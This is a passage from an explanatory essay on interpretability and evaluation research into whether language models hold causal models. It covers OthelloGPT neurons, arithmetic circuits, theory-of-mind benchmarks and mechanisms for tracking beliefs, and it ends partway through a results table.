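*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* followed this up in 2025 by fitting every neuron with a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one late layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing those neurons with their trees hardly affected the network's accuracy, whereas removing them greatly reduced it.

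The study also tested whether the rules are separate. A move to a given square can be legal because it traps discs along a diagonal, for example, or because it traps discs along a row. The researchers disabled the neurons whose trees matched one such line, then compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where a different line did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the centre:

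| Effect on the legal move | Legal through the targeted line | Legal through another line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

If one component checked every line, disabling it would have had the same effect in both columns. If each line had entirely separate neurons, the second column would have been close to zero. The network is somewhere in between. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

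Some of the network's computation is not local. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found that the attention layers copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, and considers the results mild evidence against treating single neurons as separate rules. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues reported that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the opponent could make. A network with general rules would need such categories, but many local rules could together produce the same categories. Cao and colleagues have not yet edited the activations to test whether the network uses them.

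The number of rules is also weaker evidence than it seems. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. A transformer can't do this within its activations, because each layer can use only what the layers before it computed for earlier moves, so the network can't start from the finished board of the previous move. It also has to check all the squares at once. Even a network built around a single rule about trapping discs would therefore need a copy of that rule for each square. For such reasons, commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested that a large collection of local rules may be close to the best solution for this kind of network.

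### Addition in language models

Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in language models in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) summarises this and related work. The models combine several partial results, such as whether the sum is even, its last digit and its rough size, instead of adding digit by digit. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the sum at about 92 and another computes that it ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

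A network can also learn a more unified method. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others trained a small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, on which 55 + 71 makes 13. It first memorised the examples in its training data and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get new sums right too. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add the angles. It scores each possible answer *n* by a sum of the form

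cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *n*) / 113)

over five different values of *k*. Every term is at its maximum when *n* is the right answer, and wrong answers that score well on one term score badly on others. For part of the training, the memorised answers and the general method existed side by side, and the researchers could measure each by disabling the other.

More recent work blurs the contrast between tricks and methods. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places around it. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of a middle layer, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary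 sums.

The evidence comes from patching activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked in at least 40% of cases across months, weekdays and hours, and for months it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. In the other direction, activations from the question about August made the model complete an ordinary sum with 14. Patching in this direction succeeded more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

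These results avoid much of the difficulty that Sutter and colleagues raised, because the translations were linear, the researchers trained them separately for each task, and the patches still worked between tasks. In another experiment, probes trained only on ordinary sums could steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to make the edits ten times stronger than the natural activations.

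The shared addition also explains some of the model's mistakes. For intervals of up to a year, the model gave the right month 82% of the time, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year. For longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, where the sum is 30, patching showed that the model had the correct sum in 63% of the cases where its answer was wrong. In those cases, it went wrong when converting the sum into a month.

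Yet the 28 neurons divide into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum in a cycle of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A cluster with a cycle of 2 detects whether the sum is odd or even, which is one of the tricks in the earlier accounts. So the same computation looks like a collection of tricks when researchers examine the clusters, and like a single method when they examine what all the tasks share. A method can have parts without being a collection of shortcuts, as long as the parts work together in every case. Column addition, for example, has separate steps for units and tens.

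### Principled and shallow routes side by side

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models generally contain a "motley mix" of memorised text, crude associations and general methods, which run in parallel and all affect the output. They compare the output to the verdict of a very large committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route uses the words "plays" and "sport" to make every sport more likely, while another uses the name to make basketball more likely.

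In a more general test from 2025, Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that matter only for particular inputs. The models became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but their logical reasoning was about as good as before. This suggests that some general mechanisms are at least partly separate from the memorised material.

Principled and shallow mechanisms in a model can also conflict. Studies of logical arguments found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's form but can be overridden by others that respond to its content. The models were less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than another valid argument about apples and fruit. Finding a principled mechanism in a network therefore doesn't establish that it determines the answers. In ordinary cases the two kinds of mechanism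 agree, so accuracy on them doesn't show which matters more. A tester needs cases where they disagree, such as a glass that slides off a table onto a trampoline. The association between falling glasses and breaking favours "it shatters", while a causal model of what breaks glass favours "it bounces".

### Kind or degree

Addition shows why it is hard to draw a line between a unified model and a collection of shortcuts. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. Column addition needs only 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A system that combined a table of last digits with rough estimates of size would fall between the two. If we judge these systems only by how many rules they have, they differ in degree.

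Rules can also share components to varying degrees. Davies's standard for tacit knowledge requires a single component to produce all the answers that belong together. The Othello experiment measured something close to this. Disabling the neurons for one line lowered the probability of moves that depended on that line, and lowered the probability of moves that depended on other lines by half as much, so the components partly overlap. Llama's addition neurons come closer to the standard, because four kinds of question depend on the same neurons.

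The difference between a unified model and many shortcuts looks most like a difference in kind when the inputs are unfamiliar. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell gives the example of Othello on a 10-by-10 board. Someone who knows the rule about trapping discs can play on it immediately, but a network with separate rules for each of the original 64 squares has none for the other 36. The Othello network has no tokens for moves to those squares, so a fair test would have to add them and then measure how many games the network needs before its moves there are legal. If it needed almost as many as an untrained network, its rules would have no general component to reuse. If it needed only a few, some of what it had learned would apply beyond the original squares. Because the result is a number of games, even this test would measure the difference as a matter of degree.

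People's knowledge is patchy too. Most people know some multiplication facts by heart and calculate others, and they tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. If using shortcuts ruled out having a causal model, few people would have one. Mitchell thinks people probably combine abstract models with shortcuts, but that limited memory and energy force them to rely on abstraction more than a network does, since a network can store enormous numbers of rules. Beckmann and Queloz add that people can notice when a shortcut fails, override it and look for a simpler principle. So finding shortcuts in a language model is not enough to show that it lacks a causal model, though the comparison with people provides no evidence that it has one.

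Researchers have traced some of the mechanisms behind particular tasks, but they currently have no complete account of any large model, so they cannot rule out that shortcuts contribute to a given answer.

A tester can still measure how far one component accounts for a chosen set of answers. For example, the tester might hypothesize that a language model has a single variable for whether something has support. They could train a linear translation on stories about glasses and tables, then insert "no support" into stories about lamps, books and climbers. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict that each of them falls. It should not predict a fall in a story set on an orbiting space station, but a model that had only linked missing support with falling would.

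## Testing for a causal model of minds from behaviour

A language model that passes a false-belief test may be working out what the character believes, or it may be completing a familiar kind of story. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tests in a study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, about as many as six-year-old children do. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

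Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details of this story, and of one in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. After each change the character in question should know the truth, but GPT-3.5 still predicted the false belief:

| Change to the story | Probability of the false belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
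| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

In a causal model of Sam, a single belief about the bag would affect everything she does with it. GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag were not consistent with a single belief. It predicted that she believes the bag holds chocolate, but also that she is delighted to have found it because she loves popcorn (58%). When Ullman accidentally typed an extra space between two sentences, the second answer changed to chocolate.

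Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than average scores. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned a general method. The comparison holds only if the altered stories are easy for anyone who understands beliefs. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, later qualified this by citing an experiment in which adults also did worse on altered versions, though still significantly better than language models. They added that a model could fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't know what "transparent" means.

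Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen found roughly this kind of failure in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024). They altered the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. In these cases, the model may be right about how belief leads to action but wrong about how the world affects what a person sees.

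### Stories that no model has read

Kosinski's and Ullman's stories are public, so newer models may have trained on them. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that builds new stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something. The program records who has seen what to work out the right answers. It also searches for stories that a particular language model finds hard, by trying several continuations and extending those that produce the most wrong answers.

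Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and GPT-4o were each tested on stories selected because that model did badly on them. Their lowest accuracies on any of the 18 types of story were 0% for Llama and 9% for GPT-4o. On a sample of questions from all types, Llama answered 57% correctly and GPT-4o 61%.

GPT-4o also failed many questions that did not require tracking each character's beliefs. For about half the questions, the answer was the same whichever character the question named, so a model only had to follow the events. GPT-4o answered 37% of these correctly, compared with 58% of the questions where the characters' beliefs differed.

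*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) compares questions about beliefs and events more directly. In its generated stories, people move between rooms for 100 steps. One question asks where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. A matched question with the same answer asks where Alice went after Bob and Charlie were in a room with her. All the models in this comparison, including GPT-5.4, did much worse on the belief question. Twelve students who answered belief questions about such stories averaged 96%. However, part of the models' gap may come from the difficulty of finding the right event in a long story, because only the matched question specifies which event to look for.

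Asking about more deeply nested beliefs often doesn't make a test harder to pass with shortcuts. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where it was moved to. In Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only 3 of the 120 questions at this depth required a reader to use four different events.

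You et al. wrote new questions that did require this. When four recent models answered without written reasoning, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% for a single belief to 20.0% for four nested beliefs. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People answered 6.7% of the four-level questions correctly, though they were not allowed to reread the stories. Failure at this depth is therefore weak evidence that a model has no theory of mind.

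### What reasoning models changed

With written reasoning switched on, the same four models averaged 60.5% on four-level questions. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested how much reasoning helps with Ullman's alterations. They wrote new stories on the same principles, in case the models had seen the originals. Each cell below averages the scores for two questions about one story, where 1 means a correct answer with a correct explanation:

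| Alteration | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled container is transparent | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Character cannot read the label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Trusted friend reveals the contents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Character filled and labelled the container | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
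| Object is on the containers, not in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character hears about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

De Haan and colleagues suggest that the two alterations the models still fail are harder than they look, because people solve them by picturing the scene. That doesn't fully explain the results, since most of the models handled a transparent container in the label story. But Ullman states outright in the original label story that one can see what is inside, and leaves the reader to infer this in the moved-object story. The new versions may differ in the same way.

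Claude's written reasoning suggests another explanation, which is that it treated the altered stories as the standard test. In the story where somebody moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, it identified "a classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer, which was wrong. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the mistake. There was only one story per alteration, so the results don't show which of the two explanations is right.

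The habit of expecting a false belief also shows up in a larger set of results. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi, an older benchmark of Sally-Anne stories:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
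| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |

A program that always named the object's original place would score 100% in the first column and could score 0% in the second. At high effort, o3-mini's results are closer to that program's than to those of a reader who tracks what each character saw. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. When You and colleagues used a program to check second-order questions in the original ToMi, it agreed with only 68% of the answers to those classed by the benchmark as not requiring theory of mind. But errors at that rate would not reduce a perfect score to 28.5%. A fair test therefore needs as many true beliefs as false ones, with separate scores for each.

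### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about whether language models have a theory of mind arises because researchers use the term differently. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people. Others mean that it reaches those answers by the same computation, and some of these also require the computation to be a theory of how mental states cause behaviour.

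Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a test of self-recognition, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, it has probably recognised itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not be evidence that it recognised itself. The test could still be valid for animals.

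They also describe "training away", in which a developer can raise a model's scores by training it on the questions it failed, without changing its method. They recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed. That excludes many of the most capable models, and testing those requires researchers to keep generating new questions.

A model that gives the same answers as people may also fail to act well on those answers. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, tests what Matthew Riemer and colleagues in 2025 called functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others. They distinguished this from literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. Suppose a partner in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. A model that predicts "rock" every time but still chooses its own moves at random has literal but not functional theory of mind.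 Riemer and colleagues found this kind of gap in many open models, even with very simple partners. They argue that test questions are informative about people because we can expect people to reason consistently across questions, which is not a safe assumption for language models.

Newer models are better at acting on beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that give somebody a particular belief. The differences it lists between average scores on false-belief tasks imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and zero for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

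Success of this kind doesn't require a causal model of minds, and people often succeed without using one. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that people have a causal understanding of mental states and can use it to plan how to change someone's mind, but that they rely on it less as the conversation becomes more natural. To detect a causal model, a tester has to look at how a system's answers relate to one another, including answers that differ from a typical person's.

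### Two containers and 243 stories

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues designed their study around such relations and looked for three properties. A model of minds is coherent if it systematically combines beliefs, desires and costs to predict actions. It is abstract if it works the same way in settings that differ only on the surface. It is consistent if its inferences from actions back to mental states agree with its predictions from mental states to actions.

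In the main story, Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, but Jason can't see inside and has to rely on his beliefs about the contents. He may like both fruits or only one. He can go to one container and take one piece of fruit from it.

With 9 possible combinations of contents, 9 of beliefs about them and 3 of likes and dislikes, the story has 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 versions. Muchovej and colleagues gave all of them to GPT-4o and asked which container Jason would open. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "box" and "basket" as the next word.

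They compared these with the choices of a small program that weighs Jason's beliefs and desires against the effort of walking, and with simpler programs that leave out some of these factors. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program's best. This is evidence of coherence, but the test is easy. Walking to the basket makes sense only if Jason thinks the basket contains something he likes and the box doesn't, which is the case in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. A program that always answered "box" would therefore be right in 23/27, or 85%, of the stories. GPT-4o correctly predicted the longer walk in some stories, so it was not simply choosing whatever was nearest.

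Each combination of belief and desire appears in nine of the 243 stories, and the right answer is the same in all nine because the real contents can't affect Jason's choice. If a model's prediction changes when only the real contents change, it is treating facts that Jason cannot know as causes of his behaviour.

### The film festival

To test abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues replaced the fruit with films. The character is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. A film can be action, romance or action-romance. The character has beliefs about the films' genres and likes action, romance or both. Each fruit story has a counterpart in which the earlier film replaces the nearby box and the later film replaces the distant basket.

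A system that used the same causal model for both should give closely matching answers. Muchovej and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to infer the character's beliefs, desires or both from an action. They then calculated how well its answers in one setting predicted those in the other, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match:

| Answer required | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
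| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o may have something like an abstract representation of beliefs, but not of mental states in general. An advantage of the procedure is that the model doesn't have to resemble people. A model with strange but stable ideas about human behaviour would do well, because those ideas would affect both settings equally.

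However, the two settings are less alike than the study assumes. Suppose Jason likes apples, dislikes oranges, and thinks the box holds both and the basket only apples. He should open the box, since he can take an apple and leave the oranges. In the matching film example, someone who likes action and dislikes romance can see an action-romance that starts in 5 minutes or a pure action film that starts in 90. They can't watch the action without the romance, so it could make sense to wait for the pure action film.

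A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a perfectly coherent reasoner who assumes that any romance spoils a film for someone who dislikes romance, and likewise for action. In both settings it chooses the more distant option in 4 of the 27 combinations, but only 2 of these are the same. The correlation between its two sets of choices is

(2/27 − (4/27)²) / ((4/27) × (23/27)) ≈ 0.41

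If it instead treats a mixed film as half as good and waiting as having almost no downside, the correlation is about 0.78. GPT-4o's 0.48 for actions falls between these figures, so a single set of principles applied sensibly to both settings could have produced it. A correlation well below 1 is therefore weak evidence against an abstract model here, though the calculation doesn't show that GPT-4o reasoned from such principles.

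The distant options also differ in how long they take. Fifty steps take less than a minute, but the later film means waiting an extra 85 minutes. Someone might gladly cross a room for an apple and still refuse to wait for a better film. Because so few combinations favour the distant option, judging the walk or the wait differently in only a few of them can change the correlation a great deal.

The inferences about desires have the same problem. If somebody skips an action-romance to wait for a pure action film, a natural explanation is that they dislike romance. But if somebody walks past a box that they believe holds apples and oranges to reach a basket of apples, disliking oranges doesn't explain it. Inferring a dislike in the first case but not the second could reflect good judgement.

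A high correlation would also be limited evidence, because the two settings have the same variables and arrows under different names. A system could pass with one model of a lone person choosing between two options. Passing would not show that it had what Chandra and colleagues call a theory, from which it could build models of other situations.

### Running the model backwards

The test for consistency uses Bayes' rule, as in the story about the food trucks. Suppose a language model predicts that Jason will cross the room with probability 0.9 if he has belief A and 0.1 if he has belief B. If the two beliefs are equally likely beforehand, seeing him cross should make belief A much more likely:

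P(A | crosses) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the language model gives 0.5 when asked directly what Jason believes, its inference doesn't match its own predictions. The test can detect this inconsistency without human answers. A model that expected people to avoid fruit they like could still pass if it inferred beliefs using the same assumption.

The answer also depends on how likely the beliefs seemed before Jason moved. If the language model had given belief A a probability of only 0.1, then

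P(A | crosses) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

In that case, 0.5 is correct. A tester therefore has to ask about Jason's beliefs before revealing what he does, and use those answers in the calculation instead of assuming equal probabilities.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's direct inferences with those calculated from its predictions. The correlations were well short of perfect in both settings. A system might have a causal model without following Bayes' rule, so they added a looser test, the validity evaluation. They put the mental state that the language model inferred from an action into a new story and ask the model what the character will do. The inference passes if the model predicts the original action.

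For example, suppose Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket. The language model could infer that he thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, or that he thinks the basket holds both fruits. Either inference passes if the language model then predicts that he will walk to the basket. Inferring that he expects apples in the box should fail, because he would then have had no reason to walk. GPT-4o did not score perfectly on this test either.

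A perfect score may not have been possible, because some stories describe actions that the full program would never predict. If Jason likes both fruits, no belief about the containers gives him a reason to walk to the basket, but 9 of the 54 prompts that ask about beliefs describe such a case. Of the 162 prompts that ask about desires, 45 describe a walk that no permitted desire would explain. Unless the scoring leaves these cases out, a system that predicted actions exactly as the full program does could score at most 83% for beliefs and 72% for desires.

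Muchovej and colleagues overstate their results when they write that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated". A score below the maximum shows only that the two don't match fully, so they could still be partly connected. For example, a language model might predict actions well but be poor at inferring the mental states behind them.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system that avoids this weakness. A language model generates hypotheses about what a person might be thinking and estimates how likely the person's action would be under each one. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule. The combination did better than language models alone, even when those models reasoned in steps. The language models could therefore supply some of the knowledge needed to infer mental states, but they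 did not use it fully when asked for the answer directly.

### How far the result reaches

The study tested only one language model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to perform similarly, because Vafa and colleagues had found that language models struggle to recover causal models from regularities in data. But the main networks Vafa and colleagues studied were trained from scratch on taxi routes or board games, so they are a poor guide to how a much larger model trained on human writing will predict people's choices. Tiehen's argument would apply to any model trained on text, but this result could change with the next model tested.

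GPT-4o also could not reason in writing, because the researchers used the probabilities of its next word. This is a reasonable way to measure its immediate answer, but reasoning models now do much better on nested beliefs when they can write out their steps, so the result is little evidence of what those models can do. Fine-tuning also makes the probabilities harder to interpret, because it often leads a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer. If GPT-4o gave "box" 99% in one story and 97% in another, we could infer little from that small difference about how strongly it expected each choice.

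The study reports no scores for people on its measures of abstractness and consistency. The human-like program is a set of rules, so its answers are perfectly consistent. People make mistakes, give different answers on different days and often ignore how common a belief was to begin with. If people's answers to the fruit and film stories correlated at 0.6, GPT-4o's 0.48 would be much weaker evidence that it has no theory of mind, whereas a correlation of 0.95 would make that conclusion much stronger.

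### Repeating the test on a current model

As of early December 2026, no replication on newer models appears to have been published. The code, data and prompts are public, so a replication would be fairly easy. Each setting has 243 prompts about actions, 54 about beliefs, 162 about desires and 18 about beliefs and desires together. The two settings have 954 prompts in total, which would produce 47,700 answers if the tester runs each prompt 50 times.

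Repeated runs are necessary for reasoning models because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning that came before it. The tester can instead count how often the model chooses each option. With 50 runs, the standard error of this share is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

It also helps to split the runs of one setting into two halves and correlate the halves. If a model's answers to the fruit stories correlate at only 0.8 between the two halves, a correlation of 0.7 with its answers to the film stories is nearly as high as the noise allows.

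One way to fix the film story is to offer a choice of separate films at each screening, so that a character who expects both action and romance can pick one, as Jason can pick an apple. The tester should also vary the costs, for example by placing the basket 5, 50 or 500 steps away and starting the later film after 10, 30 or 90 minutes. A model with a single set of principles may weight steps and minutes differently, but a higher cost should never make the farther basket or the later film a more likely choice. Intermediate costs would also produce more cases in which that choice is right.

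For the consistency test, the tester needs to collect the model's predictions about the character's beliefs and desires before showing it what the character did. The tester should separately score actions to which the model assigns almost no probability, since any explanation for them will look poor. People should answer a sample of the same prompts, with the text in front of them.

To test for a theory instead of one reusable model, the tester can add stories with a different structure. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Jason and knows what he likes, but she has seen somebody swap the contents of the containers while he was out. She should go to the container that he believes holds his favourite fruit. A system that sends her to the fruit's real location is predicting Jason's behaviour from a fact he doesn't know. The tester also needs control stories in which Jason watches the swap, because a system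 that always assumes false beliefs would get the first version right and the control wrong.

The tester should run every test twice, once with written reasoning on and once with it off. As with questions about causal graphs, a reasoning model could pass the consistency test by writing out the calculation, without a causal model in its activations. If it is also consistent without writing anything down, it is more plausible that it uses one internal model for both prediction and inference, though training could also have produced separate mechanisms that give consistent answers. To distinguish these possibilities, the tester has to change the network's internal record of Jason's belief and check whether its predictions and inferences change together.

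## How language models keep track of beliefs internally

Researchers have begun to look, mostly by patching, for internal records of characters' beliefs in language models whose weights are public. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning first.

### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither character can see what the other does, Bob believes the bottle contains beer but has no belief about what the cup contains, so the right answer when asked what he believes is in the cup is "unknown".

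Attention heads do most of the work in their account. A head computes a list of numbers at the current token, the query, and another list at each earlier token, the key. The better a query matches a key, the more information the head copies from that earlier token. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the process has four steps:

1. The network gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a pattern of activations that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first.
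2. At the word "beer", the network stores the IDs of Bob and the bottle next to the ID of the beer. This binds the three together.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the network copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt. This copy is a pointer, and the matching copy at "beer" is its address. An attention head matches the two and brings back the ID stored beside the address, which means "first drink".
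4. That ID now acts as a pointer itself. It matches an address at the word "beer", and another head brings back the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The address is stored with a piece of information, and a matching pointer lets the network find it later. The researchers suggest that networks learn this method because they process a story before they reach the question, when they can't prepare an answer to every possible question but can label what they store.

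### Evidence from swapped activations

In the most convincing experiment, the model gives an answer that is wrong for both stories. Suppose the answer to a question about the original story is "coffee", its second drink. A second story has new drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, so the answer to the same question is "tea", its first drink. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the model's run on the second story into its run on the original. If these activations carried the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If they carried only the ID for "first drink", it should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story.

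In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, copying at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The network therefore holds a pointer to the word before it retrieves the word itself.

To test the binding, the researchers ran another experiment using a version of the story with its two sentences in the opposite order. They swapped the activations at the two drink words, which swapped the addresses but left the pointer unchanged. The model then named the other drink, most reliably when the swap was at layers 33 to 38.

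If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues think the network creates a visibility ID at this sentence and uses another lookback to retrieve it. They copied activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he cannot, and checked where this changed "unknown" to "coffee":

| Activations copied | Layers at which the answer changed |
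|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| Both | after 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither change works alone. This is expected if the model uses a lookback, because the pointer and the address no longer match when only one of them is changed. The evidence is less clear about what this lookback retrieves, but it suggests Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model find the drink that Carla poured when asked about Bob.

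The researchers found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. They also found signs of it on BigToM, an existing benchmark with true and false beliefs, although on BigToM the 70-billion-weight Llama stored the pointers in different directions of its activations. None of the three models could answer reliably when there were three characters and some saw others act.

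Nobody in the main stories has a false belief, since Bob is either right about a drink or has no belief about it. The prompt also tells the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, so the model had to apply this rule but not supply it. The experiments show in detail how a network keeps records for each character, but the same kind of record could store facts that have nothing to do with beliefs, such as who owns which coat.

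### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested whether the machinery behind false-belief answers is specific to minds. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analyses in Gemma-2-27B-it. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice would look for it on Elm Avenue. In the matching photograph story, somebody photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The third task uses Python code such as this:

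```
a = ['K', 'R', 'T']
b = a.copy()
a[1] = 'S'
```

Python counts from zero, so the last line replaces 'R' with 'S' in list `a`. List `b` is a separate copy, so `b[1]` is still 'R'. If the second line were `b = a`, both names would refer to the same list, and `b[1]` would be 'S'. The stories can be changed in a similar way, so that Alice watches the truck move or the photographer arrives after the move. In each task, a record of the world (Alice's belief, the photograph or list `b`) either keeps its old content or reflects the change.

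To measure what each attention head contributes, the researchers used logits. A logit is the raw score a network computes for a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Each probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the logit, so a lead of 1 logit makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable. The patching score for a head is

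score = (logit of *B* − logit of *A*) after the patch − (logit of *B* − logit of *A*) before it

Here *A* is the correct answer to the prompt, and *B* is the answer the patch should produce if the head carries the property being tested. Suppose *A* is "Elm", with a logit of 12, and *B* is "Juniper", with a logit of 7, and patching one head changes the logits to 10 and 9. The score is −1 − (−5) = 4. The model still answers "Elm", but the patch has reduced the gap between the two logits from 5 to 1.

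Sahin and colleagues looked for heads that register divergence, meaning that a record no longer matches the world, by pairing stories with the same correct answer. In one, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm to Juniper; in the other, she watches it move from Juniper to Elm. She would go to Elm in both, so copying a head from the second story into the first would change nothing if the head carries only the answer. If the head marks her belief as up to date, copying it should shift the answer to Juniper, where the truck is now. To find the heads that retrieve the answer, they paired stories that differed only in which street came first.

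The divergence heads lie mostly in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen's 48 layers, and the retrieval heads in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of scores correlate only weakly (0.26). When a pair of stories differed in both respects, each head's score was close to the sum of its two separate scores, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers then compared the scores of all 1,920 heads between tasks, counting negative scores as zero:

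| Tasks compared | Correlation of divergence scores | Correlation of retrieval scores |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
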